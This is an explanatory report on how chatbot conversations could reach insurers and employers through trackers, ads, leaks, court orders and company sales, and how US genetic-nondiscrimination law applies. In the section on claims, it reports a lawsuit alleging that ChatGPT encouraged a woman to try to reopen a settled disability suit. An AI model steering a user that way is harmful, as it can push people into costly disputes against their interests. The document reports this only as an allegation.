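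In these studies, "third party" covers companies with different roles. Claude's website, for example, sent a page title containing a keyword from the prompt to Intercom, which ran its customer support messenger. A support contractor has less reason to build profiles of people than an advertising company does. Gemini contacted no outside companies, but it sent the page title to Google's own analytics service, Google Analytics.

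*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and mobile apps of nine chatbots and found that several sent chat titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies, often with identifiers that persist over time. Users can limit tracking somewhat by using private chat modes, which Jazlan and colleagues found reduced it substantially. Refusing cookies seems to help less. In *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, Rijo (2026) reports that about 81% of the third-party services stayed active after a user rejected cookies.

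These studies show that advertising and analytics companies receive chat data, but none of them traces where the data goes next. Large advertising companies mostly earn money by using their profiles of people to place adverts, so they have a commercial reason not to give those profiles to customers. A chat title would have to pass through at least one more company to reach an underwriter.

### What chatbot companies share with advertisers

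OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and by August it had launched them in countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. The adverts appear to adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI chooses them using the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, past chats and stored memories.

OpenAI says in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address or IP address, only totals such as views and clicks. It also bars adverts near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Under these terms, a life insurer that OpenAI accepted as an advertiser could not learn from OpenAI which users had mentioned Huntington's disease.

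An insurer might still learn something about a person from a click on its advert. Advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints" and targeting choices to help it decide where an advert belongs. If a life insurer aimed an advert at conversations about mortgages, it could guess that people who clicked had been discussing mortgages. Some of them would then enter their names in its quote form, and the insurer could link each name to a likely topic without seeing the chat. OpenAI's health exclusion should prevent the most worrying cases. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also promises guardrails against narrow targeting.

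But the exclusion concerns where an advert appears. OpenAI does not specify on its help page whether a past conversation about low mood could influence which advert someone sees next to a recipe. Advertisers do receive text in one case. Users can message some of them through an advert, and the advertiser sees those messages but not the rest of the chat. A user who asked an insurer this way whether it covers people with depression would be disclosing the trait directly.

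OpenAI updated its US privacy policy on April 30, 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the new version allows OpenAI to receive information from advertisers, including what users buy from them. An insurer might tell OpenAI that someone had bought a policy, but it would not get that person's chats in return under this clause. OpenAI also shares what it calls "limited data" with marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites, unless users opt out. It says it does not sell personal data. None of this allows an insurer to buy chat logs from OpenAI, but the company could change its policy again, as it has while its advertising business has grown.

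Meta uses people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to target adverts on Facebook and Instagram (Zoltan, 2026, *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*). When Meta announced this in October 2025, it said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and certain other sensitive subjects to show adverts. Google puts adverts into the AI answers in its search engine, but the Gemini app had none in early December 2026. According to Zoltan, Google was hiring someone to bring adverts to Gemini. Meta and OpenAI ordinarily sell advertisers access to an audience and keep the chat logs themselves.

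### Insurance apps and insurers' own chatbots

In 2026, insurers including Plymouth Rock, which sells car and home insurance in the United States, and Ageas, which sells similar policies in the United Kingdom, introduced apps inside chatbots that let people ask for a quote during a conversation.

An app of this kind generally works like a form that the chatbot fills in. The insurer specifies what it needs for a quote, such as a postcode, a type of car and a driver's age. The chatbot takes these details from the conversation or asks for them, then sends them to the insurer, which returns a price. The insurer does not need the rest of the conversation to produce the quote. In late 2025, OpenAI published rules that required app developers to request only the data a task needs and barred them from trying to reconstruct the chat log.

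A chatbot that fills in an insurance application could leak information by accident. If the form has an open field such as "reason for wanting cover", the chatbot might fill it with something the user said earlier and did not mean to share. This would seldom matter much for car insurance, but a life or disability insurer would have to ask about health, and the chatbot could then pass on a diagnosis. The applicant would probably expect the insurer to see the answers to its questions, but might not expect it to receive an explanation drawn from last month's chat.

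An insurer can collect chats directly through its own chatbot. Many insurers use chatbots to answer customers' questions or take claims, and they can keep the complete conversation under the customer's name and policy number. If the insurer builds the chatbot on OpenAI's technology, OpenAI's consumer privacy policy does not apply to the content, so customers need to look at the insurer's own terms.

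In 2021, Lemonade, a US insurer that handles many claims through a chatbot, wrote on Twitter that its AI analysed videos from customers making claims and could pick up "non-verbal cues" of fraud. After an outcry, it deleted the posts and said that it did not use people's physical or personal features to judge claims and did not let AI reject claims automatically. The posts were about fraud rather than health, but they described an insurer inferring something from the way a customer communicated. Inferring depression from a customer's messages and using that inference to price their next policy would be technically similar, but remains hypothetical.

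### Chatbot accounts provided by an employer

If an employee uses a chatbot through a work account, the employer can get the full chat log more easily than anyone except the chatbot company. Business versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot come with tools that let an organisation keep, search and export employees' conversations, for example to investigate a leak or respond to a lawsuit. OpenAI's business accounts are more private than free ones with respect to advertisers, but not with respect to the employer. Employees may reasonably think of them as more private because they show no adverts.

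The products' terms let an employer access these chats, but what it may do with them depends on its own policies and on employment law. If an employee has asked a work chatbot about treatment for depression, the employer has the disclosed trait, the employee's name and the date, so it does not need to infer anything or re-identify anyone.

This route affects current employees more than job applicants. If the 40-year-old used a work account to ask about Huntington's disease, the current employer could find the conversation, but the company offering the new job could not. A prospective employer would have to get chats from a broker or a public link, or ask candidates to talk to its own chatbot.

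### Court orders, public links and breaches

Courts can require chatbot companies to keep and hand over conversations. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September. In November, she ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million de-identified logs, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were unrelated to the case. The order restricted access to the logs and their use, so it did not make them available to an insurer.

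A request for one person's chats is more relevant to insurance. For years, courts have let insurers see claimants' social media posts in some injury and disability disputes, and they could treat chats the same way. A conversation with a chatbot lacks the legal protection of one with a lawyer. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a criminal defendant had produced with Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a disability claim could later have to show that conversation to the insurer.

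An insurer could obtain chats this way only after a dispute had begun, so they would not affect the price someone was quoted, but they could affect whether the insurer paid a claim. If an applicant told a life insurer they had no mental health symptoms, and a chat from the previous month described weeks of low mood, the insurer might argue that the application was false. The evidence would be the applicant's own dated words rather than a broker's score, and the applicant would at least have a chance to explain them.

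People have also made chats public by accident. In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to share a conversation could also let search engines find it, and some seem not to have understood what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option after thousands of conversations appeared in search results. *Users Share Personal, Emotional, Confidential Info with ChatGPT* (Breaker Rolfe, 2025) reports that SafetyDetectives, a website that reviews security products, analysed conversations from this leak and found identifying details and sensitive emotional disclosures. Oliveira and colleagues found that some chatbot companies still put conversations at web addresses without access controls, which allowed trackers to read them in full. Employers already search for candidates' names online, so a public chat containing a name is probably the easiest kind for a hiring manager to find.

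Breaches expose chats that users never shared with anyone. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes how a company with three popular AI apps left a database open to the internet without a password. The database contained 116 gigabytes of logs, including users' prompts and tokens that keep people logged in. Anyone who found it could have copied it. An established insurer would take a large legal risk by knowingly buying stolen conversations, but stolen data can pass through several sellers, and the final buyer of a score based on the data may not know its source.

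### When a chatbot company is sold

A chatbot company's promises may also not bind the next owner of its chats. Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI characters, including ones that play therapists and doctors, entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a little-known company, made the opening bid of $10 million. Under the terms proposed in November, users' chats would move to the buyer without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

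The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The planned sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Each chat was linked to a user profile and an IP address, and the data included risk scores that Character.AI had given users it flagged. The buyer would not have had to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

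In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company maintained that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer." It said that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and would keep running the service, and that chats were moving so that people could go on using their accounts. The deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, and the buyer has committed to maintaining Character.AI's privacy standards. These terms are meaningfully better than the ones the attorneys general attacked. How much they protect adults will depend on whether the court makes them binding, and on what happens if the new owner later sells the company or also runs out of money.

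If an insurer obtained these logs, it would find them hard to interpret, because people use Character.AI largely for role-play. The risk scores would be simpler to use, but the insurer could not tell from a score whether fiction had been mistaken for fact.

The bankruptcy court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data and advise the court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects the sale to close around December 31. Until then, users can request a copy of their data and delete their accounts, as Bradbury notes in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (2026).

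## How would an inferred trait change an insurance decision?

An insurer could use a score based on someone's chats at almost every step, from choosing who sees an advert to checking a claim years later. There is no documented case of an insurer underwriting with chat logs from another company. But life insurers already run prescription histories, credit data and driving records through automated models, and adding a chat-based score, such as an estimated probability of depression, would be technically easy.

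### Before anyone applies

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organization of US state insurance regulators, surveyed large life insurers in 2023. About a fifth of those that answered the marketing questions used online media data in their marketing, according to the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Suppliers of the data included Google, Facebook, TikTok and the data broker Acxiom.

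A chat-derived score could exclude someone at this stage. If a broker put the 40-year-old applicant in a segment such as "likely to have anxiety", an insurer could leave that segment out of the campaign for its cheapest policy. The applicant would get no refusal letter and have no decision to challenge. They could still find the policy through an agent or a comparison site, so the exclusion would matter most to people who buy insurance only when someone offers it to them.

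### From the application form to a price

An application for life or disability insurance starts with a questionnaire about health, occupation and smoking. The insurer then orders outside data, usually with the applicant's authorisation. A prescription history can confirm a diagnosis or reveal one the applicant left out. A credit-based insurance score predicts claims from a person's record of borrowing and repayment. In traditional underwriting, the applicant also has a medical examination and gives blood and urine samples. An underwriter then reads the whole file.

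Many life insurers now offer a faster process called accelerated underwriting. A model analyses the application together with outside data, and some applicants can then skip the medical examination and samples (NAIC, *Regulatory Guidance and Considerations*, 2024). In the fastest version, often called straight-through processing, software approves and prices the policy without human review. Other applications go to an underwriter, who may ask more questions, order the tests after all or request a doctor's records.

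An insurer could feed a chat-derived score into the model that sets the price. Or it could use the score only to decide which applications to send to an underwriter, which looks milder because the underwriter can still approve them. Suppose a 40-year-old would have got automatic approval for a disability policy, but a score suggesting depression sends the application to an underwriter. The underwriter asks about mood, the applicant truthfully describes several low weeks, and the insurer excludes mental illness from the cover. The insurer could attribute the exclusion entirely to the applicant's answer, even though the underwriter only asked the question because of the score.

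A referral slows the decision and may require a blood test, but it gives people a chance to correct a mistake. That chance matters because even a fairly good screening tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Someone whose premium rises automatically because of a mistake may never find out.

An uncertain prediction can also lead to worse terms for the applicant than a precise one. Rensink and colleagues describe a hypothetical carrier of the Huntington's variant whose symptoms are predicted, with 90% accuracy, to begin between the ages of 48 and 53. They warn that insurers may respond to uncertainty by basing their decision on the earliest predicted onset, and so charge higher premiums or refuse cover. An insurer might treat a vague estimate from chatbot conversations just as cautiously, or it might decide that the estimate is too weak to use.

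### When someone makes a claim

Insurers sometimes check after a claim whether the original application was truthful. In the United States, a life insurer generally has two years from the start of a policy to contest it over a false answer. Some life insurers told the NAIC that they used AI, or were considering it, in connection with applicants' non-disclosure. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares the NAIC's surveys of four kinds of insurer and reports that home insurers use AI, or plan to use it, to search social media for signs of fraud or misrepresentation. An insurer could use a score derived from chats in the same way to choose which claims to investigate, and if the dispute went to court, it could then ask for the chats themselves.

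Whether a chat proves non-disclosure would depend on the form's wording. A question about symptoms would cover the 40-year-old's low mood, but they could truthfully answer no if the form asked only about diagnoses and treatment.

An insurer has already cited a claimant's ChatGPT conversation in court, though not to set a price or contest an application. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that Nippon Life's US company sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to try to reopen a lawsuit that had ended. She had settled a disability benefits dispute with Nippon Life in 2024. According to Insurance Business' *Nippon Life challenges OpenAI over role in settled claim*, the complaint describes ChatGPT's replies to her in some detail, including its conclusion that a message she had received was gaslighting.

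### What insurers say they use

Of the 161 life insurers that completed the NAIC's initial questions, 94 were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include generalised linear models, a statistical method that insurers have used for decades. The companies reported almost no use of neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, in pricing or underwriting, but 29 already used AI to automatically approve or deny applications.

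The outside data in these systems was mostly conventional.

| Type of data | Companies using it in pricing and underwriting (of about 48) | Companies using it in marketing (of about 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 41 | 7 |
| Demographic | 24 | 42 |
| Driving behaviour | 21 | 5 |
| Credit-based insurance scores | 20 | 0 |
| Public records | 15 | 16 |
| Online media | 0 | 19 |

None of the life insurers surveyed reported using online media, which is the best available evidence that they were not basing prices on what people wrote online. But the answers were self-reported and date from 2023, and the survey had no separate category for chatbot conversations. Six companies also reported using other kinds of "non-traditional" data, and the only examples given were measures of employer sentiment.

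NAIC staff also concluded that most of these companies did not tell customers which external data they used. The figures do not clearly support that, because companies seem to have answered the question even for data they did not use. For instance, 37 companies said they did not disclose using online media, although none of them used it. Twenty companies used credit-based scores, and 17 said they disclosed it.

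European insurers have since adopted language models quickly. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though most were at the proof-of-concept stage (EIOPA, 2026). About 64% of the reported uses were internal, such as extracting data from medical reports or assisting underwriters. According to the law firm DLA Piper, only 84 of the 957 uses involved AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, and most of those were at an early stage.

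A generative AI underwriting assistant could introduce an inferred trait into a decision without using any chatbot conversations. If it summarised a doctor's notes about poor sleep and missed appointments as "probable depression", an underwriter in a hurry might treat the phrase as a diagnosis. The insurers in EIOPA's survey named inaccurate outputs as the top risk of generative AI.

*AI in Health Care* (2026), an article in the US Society of Actuaries' magazine *The Actuary*, suggests that "actuarial pioneers" explore conversational data and try to bring it into "all stages of the insurance cycle", which include underwriting. It raises the possibility that such data might give early warning of cancer or detect dementia, subject to ethical standards, privacy safeguards and technical feasibility. This is one actuary's proposal, though it appeared in the profession's own magazine.

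### Why a model finds stand-ins for a forbidden trait

An insurer could also discriminate on a trait that it never tried to infer. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a trait that predicts claims and no permitted data captures the same information more directly. A pricing model gives weight to anything in past data that helps predict claims, whether or not it causes them. If the model has no data on the forbidden trait, it will give weight to anything correlated with that trait, because doing so improves its predictions.

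Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from car insurance, where shopping at a men's clothing store could predict claims because it indicates the customer's gender. If an insurer deleted that variable, the model would tend to rely on a less obvious one. Chats would supply many such replacements. Even if an insurer removed every mention of Huntington's disease from the 40-year-old's chats, a model might still use questions about genetic counselling, care homes or a parent's unsteady walking.

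Prince and Schwarcz explain why the insurer might not notice that its model is using signs of genetic risk. Its staff may lack the expertise to understand the model, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. Even if they can see that a question about care homes raises the price, they may not realise that this is because the question indicates genetic risk.

Better data sometimes reduces the problem. For example, if men have more car accidents only because they drive further, a stand-in for gender won't improve the insurer's predictions once it can measure mileage. Prince and Schwarcz consider the danger greatest when the forbidden trait itself causes the claims, as a gene variant or an existing illness can, because permitted data is then less likely to measure the same risk.

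"Virtually inevitable" may be too strong for rare diseases. Huntington's affects roughly one person in 10,000, so even a large insurer may have too few relevant claims for a model to learn which questions are associated with the disease. The pattern would be much clearer for common conditions such as depression or heart disease. A language model could infer Huntington's without those claims, because its general knowledge lets it connect a parent's symptoms with the disease. An investigator might find that inferred trait written down, whereas a stand-in learned from claims data may have no label.

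Prince and Schwarcz reject the defence that such pricing is acceptable because it is accurate. Legislators who ban the use of a predictive trait have already accepted that using it would be accurate. They ban it to prevent outcomes such as people struggling to find work because of worrying genetic test results, and using a stand-in for the trait leads to the same outcomes.

### Three prices for the same people

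Actuaries have turned this argument into formulas. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) compare three prices in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*. Y is the cost of a customer's claims, X is the information the insurer may use, and D is the protected trait. E[Y | X, D] is the average claims cost among customers with the same X and D.

The best-estimate price uses everything, including the protected trait:

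μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

The "unaware" price ignores the trait:

μ(X) = E[Y | X] = Σ μ(X, d) × P(d | X)

The sum runs over the possible values d of the trait, and P(d | X) is the probability of each value given the permitted information X. Because of this term, the price depends on how likely the person is to have the trait, even though the insurer never looks at it.

The discrimination-free price replaces that probability with one that is the same for everybody:

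μ*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) × P*(d)

The usual choice for P*(d) is the share of all customers who have each value of the trait.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a policy. Expected claims are $300 for someone with a certain condition and $100 for someone without it, and the law forbids the insurer to use the condition. One in ten applicants has discussed a particular topic with a chatbot. Of these 1,000 people, 30% have the condition, compared with 2% of the other 9,000. An insurer that knows only who discussed the topic would calculate these unaware prices:

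Discussed the topic: 0.30 × $300 + 0.70 × $100 = $160

Did not discuss it: 0.02 × $300 + 0.98 × $100 = $104

Altogether, 480 of the 10,000 applicants have the condition, or 4.8%. The discrimination-free price is therefore the same for everyone:

0.048 × $300 + 0.952 × $100 = $109.60

| Applicants | Number | Best-estimate price | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the topic, have the condition | 300 | $300 | $160 | $109.60 |
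| Discussed the topic, do not have it | 700 | $100 | $160 | $109.60 |
| Did not discuss it, have the condition | 180 | $300 | $104 | $109.60 |
| Did not discuss it, do not have it | 8,820 | $100 | $104 | $109.60 |

All three methods bring in the same total, $1,096,000, so the choice between them only affects how much each person pays. Under unaware pricing, 700 people without the condition pay 60% more than their expected claims because they asked about the topic, while 180 people who have the condition but never mentioned the topic pay $104.

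The discrimination-free method can still produce different prices. Suppose that people who discuss the topic cost the insurer an extra $20, whether or not they have the condition. Their unaware price rises to $180, while their discrimination-free price is $129.60. Everyone else still pays $109.60. The method keeps the $20 difference and removes the rest, which came from guessing who had the condition.

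In this second version, people with the condition still pay more on average, about $122 compared with $111, because more of them discuss the topic. A regulator who compared only the two groups' average prices might wrongly conclude that the insurer was using a proxy. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the protected trait adds no information about claims. The obvious price in that example still fails three common tests of fairness between groups, which do not measure whether the insurer is using a proxy. One of them requires prices to be distributed in the same way in each group.

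The main practical difficulty is that an insurer needs data on the protected trait to remove its influence. Someone has to know which past customers had the condition to estimate the $300 and the $100. A law that stopped insurers from collecting genetic information would also make it harder for them to check whether their prices depended on it. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that needs the trait for only some customers. It predicted claims well when much of that data was missing, but they tested it on synthetic data. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) considers insurers that receive the trait only in a form altered to protect privacy.

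The insurer also has to specify in advance which trait to correct for. That is manageable for gender, but a chat log could contain stand-ins for hundreds of conditions, and correcting for one would not correct for the others.

Actuaries do not agree on a single fair price. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes adjusting the probabilities used in pricing until the price no longer responds to the protected trait. In its numerical example, where the trait is gender and men cost more to insure, the riskiest customers pay more than even the best-estimate price for men.

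The formulas apply only where the law protects the trait. Where a disability insurer may ask applicants about depression, an unaware price based on chats would be a crude substitute for asking them on the application form.

### What insurers and their customers could gain

Insurers have a reasonable case for using more outside data. If the data replaces a medical examination, an applicant may get a decision in minutes instead of weeks, which helps someone who needs life cover to complete a mortgage. Skipping the examination also helps people who dislike needles or cannot easily take time off work. The insurer saves the cost of the examination and the underwriter's time, and competition may lead it to pass some of that saving on to customers.

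Outside data also protects honest applicants from paying for dishonest ones. A blood test can reveal that an applicant who claims not to smoke does. An insurer that drops the test needs some other check, or it will attract applicants who hide their risks.

Low-risk customers could pay less as well. In the example above, unaware pricing saves each of the 9,000 people who did not discuss the topic $5.60, or about 5%, while each of the 1,000 who did pays $50.40 more. When a minority has the higher risk, it is fairly typical for most people to get a small discount and a few to pay a large surcharge.

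Insurers already approve policies quickly using prescription histories, earlier laboratory results and credit-based scores, so most of this case does not depend on chats. An insurer claiming the same benefits for chats would have to show that chat data allowed more people to skip the examination or predicted claims that the existing data missed.

### Would chats add anything to medical records?

Chats would probably add little to what an insurer knows about someone with a diagnosis and a prescription. The insurer can already see the drug, the dose and how long the person has taken it. Pharmacy records also identify the patient, whereas questions about an illness in a chat may come from a worried spouse.

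Chats could add more to what an insurer knows about applicants who have not seen a doctor, such as the 40-year-old with low mood. The parent's Huntington's disease might appear in a doctor's notes, but insurers never read those notes for many applicants in accelerated underwriting. People may also describe drinking, sleep or loneliness more frankly to a chatbot than to a doctor. Chats are also dated, so a model could look for change over time. This is presumably why they are of interest for conditions such as dementia, where people may have symptoms for years before a diagnosis.

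But an insurer would learn the most from the chats of people whose inferred traits it is least able to check. Without a diagnosis to compare against, it could not easily tell a passing low mood from the start of a long illness.

An insurer would also have chats for only some applicants. A person might be missing from a broker's database because they use a phone app, refuse browser extensions or do not talk to chatbots about their health. Treating missing chats as a good sign would reward privacy rather than health, while treating them as a bad sign would penalise people for having no chats in the database.

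An insurer could test whether chats improve its predictions by building two models of past claims, one with its usual data and one with chats added. It could then compare their predictions for customers whose data was not used to build either model. The comparison would need to run for years, because few 40-year-olds die or become disabled soon after buying a policy. By then, people might be using chatbots quite differently.

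## What does United States genetic nondiscrimination law cover?

US federal law protects the 40-year-old applicant's conversation about a parent's Huntington's disease from most employers, but not from a life insurer. The main statute, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), restricts how health insurers and employers obtain and use genetic information. It does not cover the applicant's low mood, whether the applicant described it or a model inferred it. Some states also restrict life and disability insurers, but the newest of these laws mostly protect genetic test results, and this applicant has not taken a test.

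Congress passed GINA partly because of how states had used genetics in the past. In the Act's findings, it cited laws that allowed the sterilisation of people with supposed genetic defects, and the mandatory screening of African Americans for sickle cell anaemia in the early 1970s. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces GINA's employment rules, explained in its 2010 *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* that Congress also wanted people to be able to take genetic tests or join studies without fearing for their jobs or health coverage.

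### What counts as genetic information

Under GINA, genetic information about a person means information about any of the following:

- the person's own genetic tests
- the genetic tests of family members
- a disease or disorder that has appeared in family members
- a request for genetic services, or the use of them, by the person or a family member, including through clinical research

Genetic services include testing, counselling and education. Family members include dependents and relatives as distant as great-great-grandparents. A person's age and sex do not count as genetic information.

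A chat log can contain genetic information without mentioning DNA, because relatives' illnesses count. The applicant's remark that a parent has Huntington's counts, as would a remark that a parent has had depression. If the applicant had also told the chatbot about asking a clinic for a predictive test, that request would count even before there was a result. Congress did not define "genetic education", so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot provides it by explaining how Huntington's is inherited. That argument would make little difference for this applicant, because the parent's diagnosis already counts.

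An employer does not violate the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) by using medical information about a disease that has already appeared in an employee, even a genetic one. An applicant who developed Huntington's would have to rely on disability law for protection against discrimination over the symptoms.

A model could blur this distinction. Huntington's can affect mood, so a model given both conversations might label the applicant "possible early Huntington's". The label would suggest a present illness but depend almost entirely on the parent's diagnosis. EEOC regulations do not treat a disease as manifest if a doctor's diagnosis rests mainly on genetic information. By the same reasoning, GINA should cover the model's label.

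### What health insurers and employers may not do

Title I of GINA bars health insurers and group health plans from using genetic information to set a group's premiums, requiring someone to take a genetic test, or buying genetic information for underwriting. They also may not seek it before a person enrols. An exception covers genetic information that arrives incidentally with other data, but not information sought for underwriting.

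The Affordable Care Act already bars some insurers from pricing by health, and GINA also restricts them from obtaining genetic information. If one of these insurers bought chat logs to find applicants with sick parents, the purchase itself would break the law, even before the insurer set a price. The federal government can fine an insurer $100 a day for each person affected.

Title II applies to employers with 15 or more workers, as well as employment agencies, unions and training programmes. An employer may not refuse to hire someone, dismiss them or treat them worse because of genetic information. It also may not request, require or purchase genetic information about them, with six exceptions. Even when an exception lets an employer acquire the information, the employer may not use it to discriminate.

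Title II is much weaker against proxies. Some civil rights laws let workers challenge a neutral-looking practice because it falls more heavily on a protected group, but GINA does not allow these "disparate impact" claims. Suppose a hiring model marks down candidates who ask chatbots about care homes, and this happens to exclude many people with a family history of Huntington's. A rejected candidate could not win by showing that pattern alone, but would have to show that the employer rejected them because of genetic information. Congress provided for a commission to reconsider this rule six years after GINA passed, but Congress has not changed it.

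### Lowe v. Atlas Logistics

A Georgia case shows how broadly a court can read GINA. In 2012, someone repeatedly defecated in a warehouse where Atlas Logistics stored groceries. The company compared work schedules with the incidents to identify suspects, and asked two of them, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, for cheek swabs. A laboratory compared their DNA with DNA from the faeces, and neither man matched.

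Atlas was sued for requesting genetic information. The laboratory had measured stretches of DNA that vary between people, which can identify someone but cannot reveal their risk of disease. Atlas argued that the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) covered only tests that reveal such a risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2015) rejected this argument in its *Order* because the statute defines a genetic test by what it analyses and detects, and does not require it to predict illness.

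Judge Amy Totenberg pointed out that Congress had written an exception for some DNA tests used to identify human remains. That exception would serve little purpose if identification tests were outside the Act. The FBI had also proposed limiting the definition of a genetic test to disease-related tests, but Congress had not adopted its wording. The EEOC's own examples of genetic tests include ancestry and paternity tests, which need not reveal anything about disease.

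A jury then awarded the two men $2.2 million, according to *The Case Of GINA And The "Devious Defecator"* (2015) by Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm. GINA adopts the damages limits in federal civil rights law, which cap compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per person for the largest employers, so plaintiffs may collect much less than a jury awards.

Totenberg's reading favors workers who have given a biological sample, but it does not make an inference from text a genetic test. Under GINA, a genetic test must analyze DNA or certain other biological material, so a language model that estimated someone's risk of Huntington's from their conversations would not be performing one, however accurate the estimate. The estimate would have to qualify as genetic information in another way, such as by revealing a relative's illness.

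Some relatives' illnesses also don't count as genetic information under GINA. Totenberg's order mentions Poore v. Peterbilt, a 2012 case in which a federal court in Virginia dismissed a GINA claim about an employee's wife who had multiple sclerosis, holding that her illness was not genetic information with respect to him. A worker might therefore have no GINA claim if an employer read a chat about a spouse's symptoms, even if the employer mistook them for a parent's.

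### Could an employer lawfully buy chat logs?

Suppose a company buys candidates' chat logs from a data broker to assess their personalities, and one log mentions a parent's Huntington's disease. The company has purchased genetic information, so it would need one of the law's six exceptions. Two might apply, those for inadvertent acquisition and for commercially and publicly available material.

The exception for inadvertent acquisition seems a poor fit for a company that buys private conversations. It covers an employer that "inadvertently requests or requires family medical history" and doesn't mention purchasing it. The EEOC's rule on the *Acquisition of genetic information*, in the 2014 Code of Federal Regulations, gives examples such as a manager who overhears a conversation or receives an unsolicited email about an employee's relative, or a supervisor who sees family medical history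 on a social media page that the employee has let them view. These managers weren't looking for the information, whereas a company that deliberately buys private conversations has much more reason to expect health information in them.

The other exception lets employers acquire material that is both commercially and publicly available, such as newspapers and books. The EEOC extends it to the internet but excludes medical databases. It also excludes sources with limited access, unless the employer can show that everyone who asks routinely gets access. A broker that sold chats only to approved customers would probably be a limited-access source. If the broker sold them to anyone who paid, the employer would have a better argument that the exception applies.

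Even then, the exception does not apply if the company was looking for genetic information or was likely to find it. The EEOC's examples of likely sources are websites and discussion groups about subjects such as genetic testing. General chat logs are less focused, so a company that bought one candidate's log might claim that it did not expect to find a family illness, but this would be hard to believe if the company had bought thousands of logs. No court seems to have ruled on purchased chats, so these arguments rest on the wording of the law.

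Employers have a better case when they come across a chat by accident. If a manager searches for a candidate's name and finds a publicly shared conversation, the public-material exception may well apply, but it would not if the manager had searched for the name together with "Huntington's". Similarly, an employer that found the parent's diagnosis while searching work accounts for a leaked document could reasonably call the discovery inadvertent, but not if it had searched the accounts for the names of diseases.

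Even when an employer obtains genetic information lawfully, discrimination based on it can be hard to prove. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), genetic information from public sources is not confidential, but an employer may not use it to discriminate. A manager who has read a candidate's chat about Huntington's disease cannot forget it, and the candidate may never know that the manager read it.

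The case is harder if a broker sells the company a conclusion drawn from the chat but not the chat itself. A label such as "parent has Huntington's" would plainly be information about a relative's disease, even if a model had inferred it. But the broker might sell only a score for "risk of long absence", calculated partly from the parent's diagnosis, which would give the company no information about any relative. A rejected candidate could argue that the broker had passed on genetic information in another form, but would first have to find out that the score existed and how it was calculated.

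### How often people enforce GINA

The EEOC usually receives a few hundred GINA complaints a year, out of tens of thousands under all the laws it enforces. Most people who suspect genetic discrimination at work must complain to the EEOC before they can sue. Lowe and Reynolds did so in March 2013. The EEOC dismissed their complaints four weeks later because it was "unable to conclude" that the information established a violation, but they won in court two years after that.

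Some of the larger cases have involved medical exams for new staff. In 2023, the retailer Dollar General agreed to pay $1 million to settle an EEOC lawsuit under GINA and disability law. The agency alleged that applicants at an Alabama warehouse had to disclose relatives' illnesses, such as cancer and heart disease.

The small number of complaints could mean that employers rarely discriminate this way, or that workers rarely find out when they do. The cases above do little to show which is true, because those workers knew what their employer had asked for. Candidates rejected because of purchased chats would usually have no such question or swab to base a complaint on.

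### Life and disability insurance in Florida, California and Maryland

GINA does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) describes how state laws on genetic data vary. Massachusetts and New Mexico, for example, restrict life insurers' use of genetic data but exempt companies that can justify that use on sound actuarial principles. The exemption lets those companies use the kind of accurate prediction that GINA forbids health insurers to use.

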